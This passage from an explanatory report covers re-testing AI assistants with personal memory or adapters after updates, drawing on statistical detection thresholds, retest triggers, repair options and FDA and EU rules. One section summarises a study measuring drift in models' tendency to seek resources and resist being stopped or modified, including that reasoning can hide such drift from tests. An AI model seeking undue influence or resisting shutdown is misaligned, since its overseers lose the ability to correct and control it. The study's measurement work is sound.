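The share of affected users is 2% on both models, but five people who had a working assistant no longer do. That corresponds to about 17,000 of the 1,000,000 users (95% confidence interval: roughly 5,000 to 39,000). The developer can look for what these five accounts have in common before releasing the new model to everyone.

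A much smaller test can give early warning of a disastrous upgrade, but it isn't accurate enough to approve a good one. When Goyal and Ray used 20 of their questions to predict accuracy on the other 140, the predictions were off by about 10 points on average.

### Telling a real change from noise

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, from October 2026, borrows methods from laboratory measurement to decide whether a difference between two versions of a model is real. The paper uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Its test has 30 questions on whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. A second model classifies the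 answers.

The first calibration step is to ask the same model every question twice, so that the true difference is zero. On the questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 such comparisons looked significant, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The second step is to create changes of known strength, which the study did by training two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

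The calibration also shows how small a change the test can find. The smallest change it detects 80% of the time is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions.

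The table shows how far Qwen's share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

A developer who tested only with reasoning would have passed the model trained on 75% harmful advice. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of that model's change. Developers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so they should test with and without it. They should also report each tendency separately. In a preliminary run, the combined score for seven tendencies fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

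The study did not test user memory or developers' own updates. The closest experiment put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the original Qwen model, with reasoning on. Its answers on self-interest barely changed, but it left 55 of 790 probes unanswered, compared with none when the exchanges were correct. Testers should therefore also count missing answers.

The paper argues that a judge's errors cancel out when the same judge scores both versions. That is plausible when both models have the same snapshot, but less plausible for comparisons with and without memory, because the judge used by Al-Tawaha and colleagues made more errors when memory was present. The number of runs also limits the method. Testing one tendency with 180 probes, two samples and both reasoning settings takes 720 runs per model for each account, so a developer would probably use it on only a few dozen accounts.

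Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler statistic as part of a framework for weighing the costs and risks of AI systems:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which the type changes. Suppose the old and new versions each decline 10 of 200 requests and answer the rest, but only five of the declined requests are the same. The rate of declined requests is still 5%, but ten requests now have a different type of outcome, so D is 10/200, or 5%.

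D does not measure changes in what an answer says. If both versions answer a question about a medicine and only the new one gets the dose wrong, D stays at zero. It also counts improvements and declines the same way. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring correctness and inspecting the requests whose outcomes changed. Their conceptual paper contains no experiment, so it gives no typical values of D for comparison.

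Chance affects D too, so a tester should also calculate it for two runs of the old version. For an assistant with memory, it makes sense to calculate D for each user.

### When to test again

Certain events should trigger a new test:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A consenting user's memory has doubled in size since the last test | A new snapshot of that account |
| Six months have passed since the last test | The same, because facts go out of date even if nobody uses the account |
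| One update rewrites much of the memory or changes an adapter unusually strongly | The account before and after the update |
| New memory or search software | 300 accounts with both versions, and replays of about 30 histories |
| A new released model | The full user-by-user comparison |
| A new judge | Stored answers, scored by the old and the new judge |

The thresholds of double the size and six months are starting points that the developer can adjust after seeing how quickly failure rates change. Software can check the size and age of every account without reading its contents. The developer runs the probes on copies and deletes the copies afterwards. Warnings from a retrieval monitor can trigger extra tests, but a certificate showing that the bits are unchanged doesn't justify skipping a test.

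Some faults will develop without any of these events, so the developer should also test a new random sample every month. Suppose the developer tests 300 accounts and investigates the product if three or more are affected:

| True share of affected users | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

If 0.2% is acceptable, the developer still has a 24% chance of at least one unnecessary investigation per year. A month without an alarm is also weak evidence that the share is low. If two of the 300 users tested are affected, the true share could still be about 2.1%. To show that the share is below 1%, the developer needs the larger samples calculated earlier.

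The developer should decide in advance what to do after an alarm. For example, it could stop the rollout of a new model if more than 1% of users are confirmed to be affected, and repair individual accounts if fewer are. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend setting criteria in advance for when to involve a person, restrict an assistant's actions or stop it from writing new memories.

### Helping one affected user

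The least disruptive response is to remove the entry that causes the fault, but every response costs the user something:

| Response | When it is suitable | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or correct one entry | Tests have traced the fault to that entry | The assistant forgets a fact that may be useful elsewhere |
| Stop writing new memories | The cause is still unknown | The assistant doesn't learn anything new, and the existing fault remains |
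| Restore an earlier state | The fault began after a known snapshot | The user loses everything the assistant has learned since then |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history | The notes are incomplete or misleading | The developer has to keep the history, and other memories may change |
| Run without memory or without the adapter | The fault is serious and no repair has worked yet | The user loses all personalisation |

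Running an assistant without memory can itself be unsafe, as Wu and colleagues found when they withheld facts about the user. A user may not notice that the assistant no longer has a record of their allergy until it suggests a meal they can't safely eat. The developer should therefore tell users what has changed and offer a way to restore important facts.

Rebuilding is possible only if the original history still exists. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite the old notes without the history, none of the 48 sets recovered 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with its own notes. With the history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48 sets at a median cost of $0.76 each. Llama repaired none because it always reached its output limit first. At Qwen's price, rebuilding 1,000,000 similar memories would cost about $760,000, whereas converting their search indexes again would cost about $13,000.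 Keeping full histories also increases the damage if someone steals the data.

For adapters, Chen and colleagues' method took 38 minutes on one phone and used 20% of its battery. It works best with the user's old inputs, but it doesn't need the user's original choices.

After any of these responses, the tester should repeat the failed probes and add new ones. The tester should also include questions that require a stored fact, because the repair may have made the assistant ignore its memory.

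### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish evidence that memory is useful. The Decoder reports that, besides fact recall, ChatGPT improved at taking account of preferences (from 31.4% to 71.3%) and keeping information up to date (from 52.2% to 75.1%). At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that access to stored files improved the model's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, but neither this result nor ChatGPT's scores measure safety.

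Google DeepMind organises its list of model cards by released model, with no separate entry for Gemini's memory of past chats. A change to the memory software could therefore change how Gemini behaves for many users without a new model appearing on the list. To make a safety result useful for people with long chat histories, a developer would have to state how it chose the test accounts, how large their memories were, whether memory was on and which version of the memory software was running.

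### What the rules ask

Medical device regulators have already dealt with products that change after approval. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

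Under the guidance, manufacturers should state whether a change will be the same on all devices or will differ between clinical sites or individual patients. A newly released model is the same on all devices, while a personal adapter differs between patients. For changes that differ, a manufacturer would have to explain how it will check versions that do not exist yet, and the explanation could include a schedule of triggers, limits and responses.

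Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Providers must also monitor their systems after release and reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk is relevant to assistants with memory, which may store their own mistaken answers and use them again.

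As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act's current consolidated text shows which dates apply. The FDA guidance covers medical devices, and the EU's high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so having a memory does not by itself bring an ordinary chat assistant under either.
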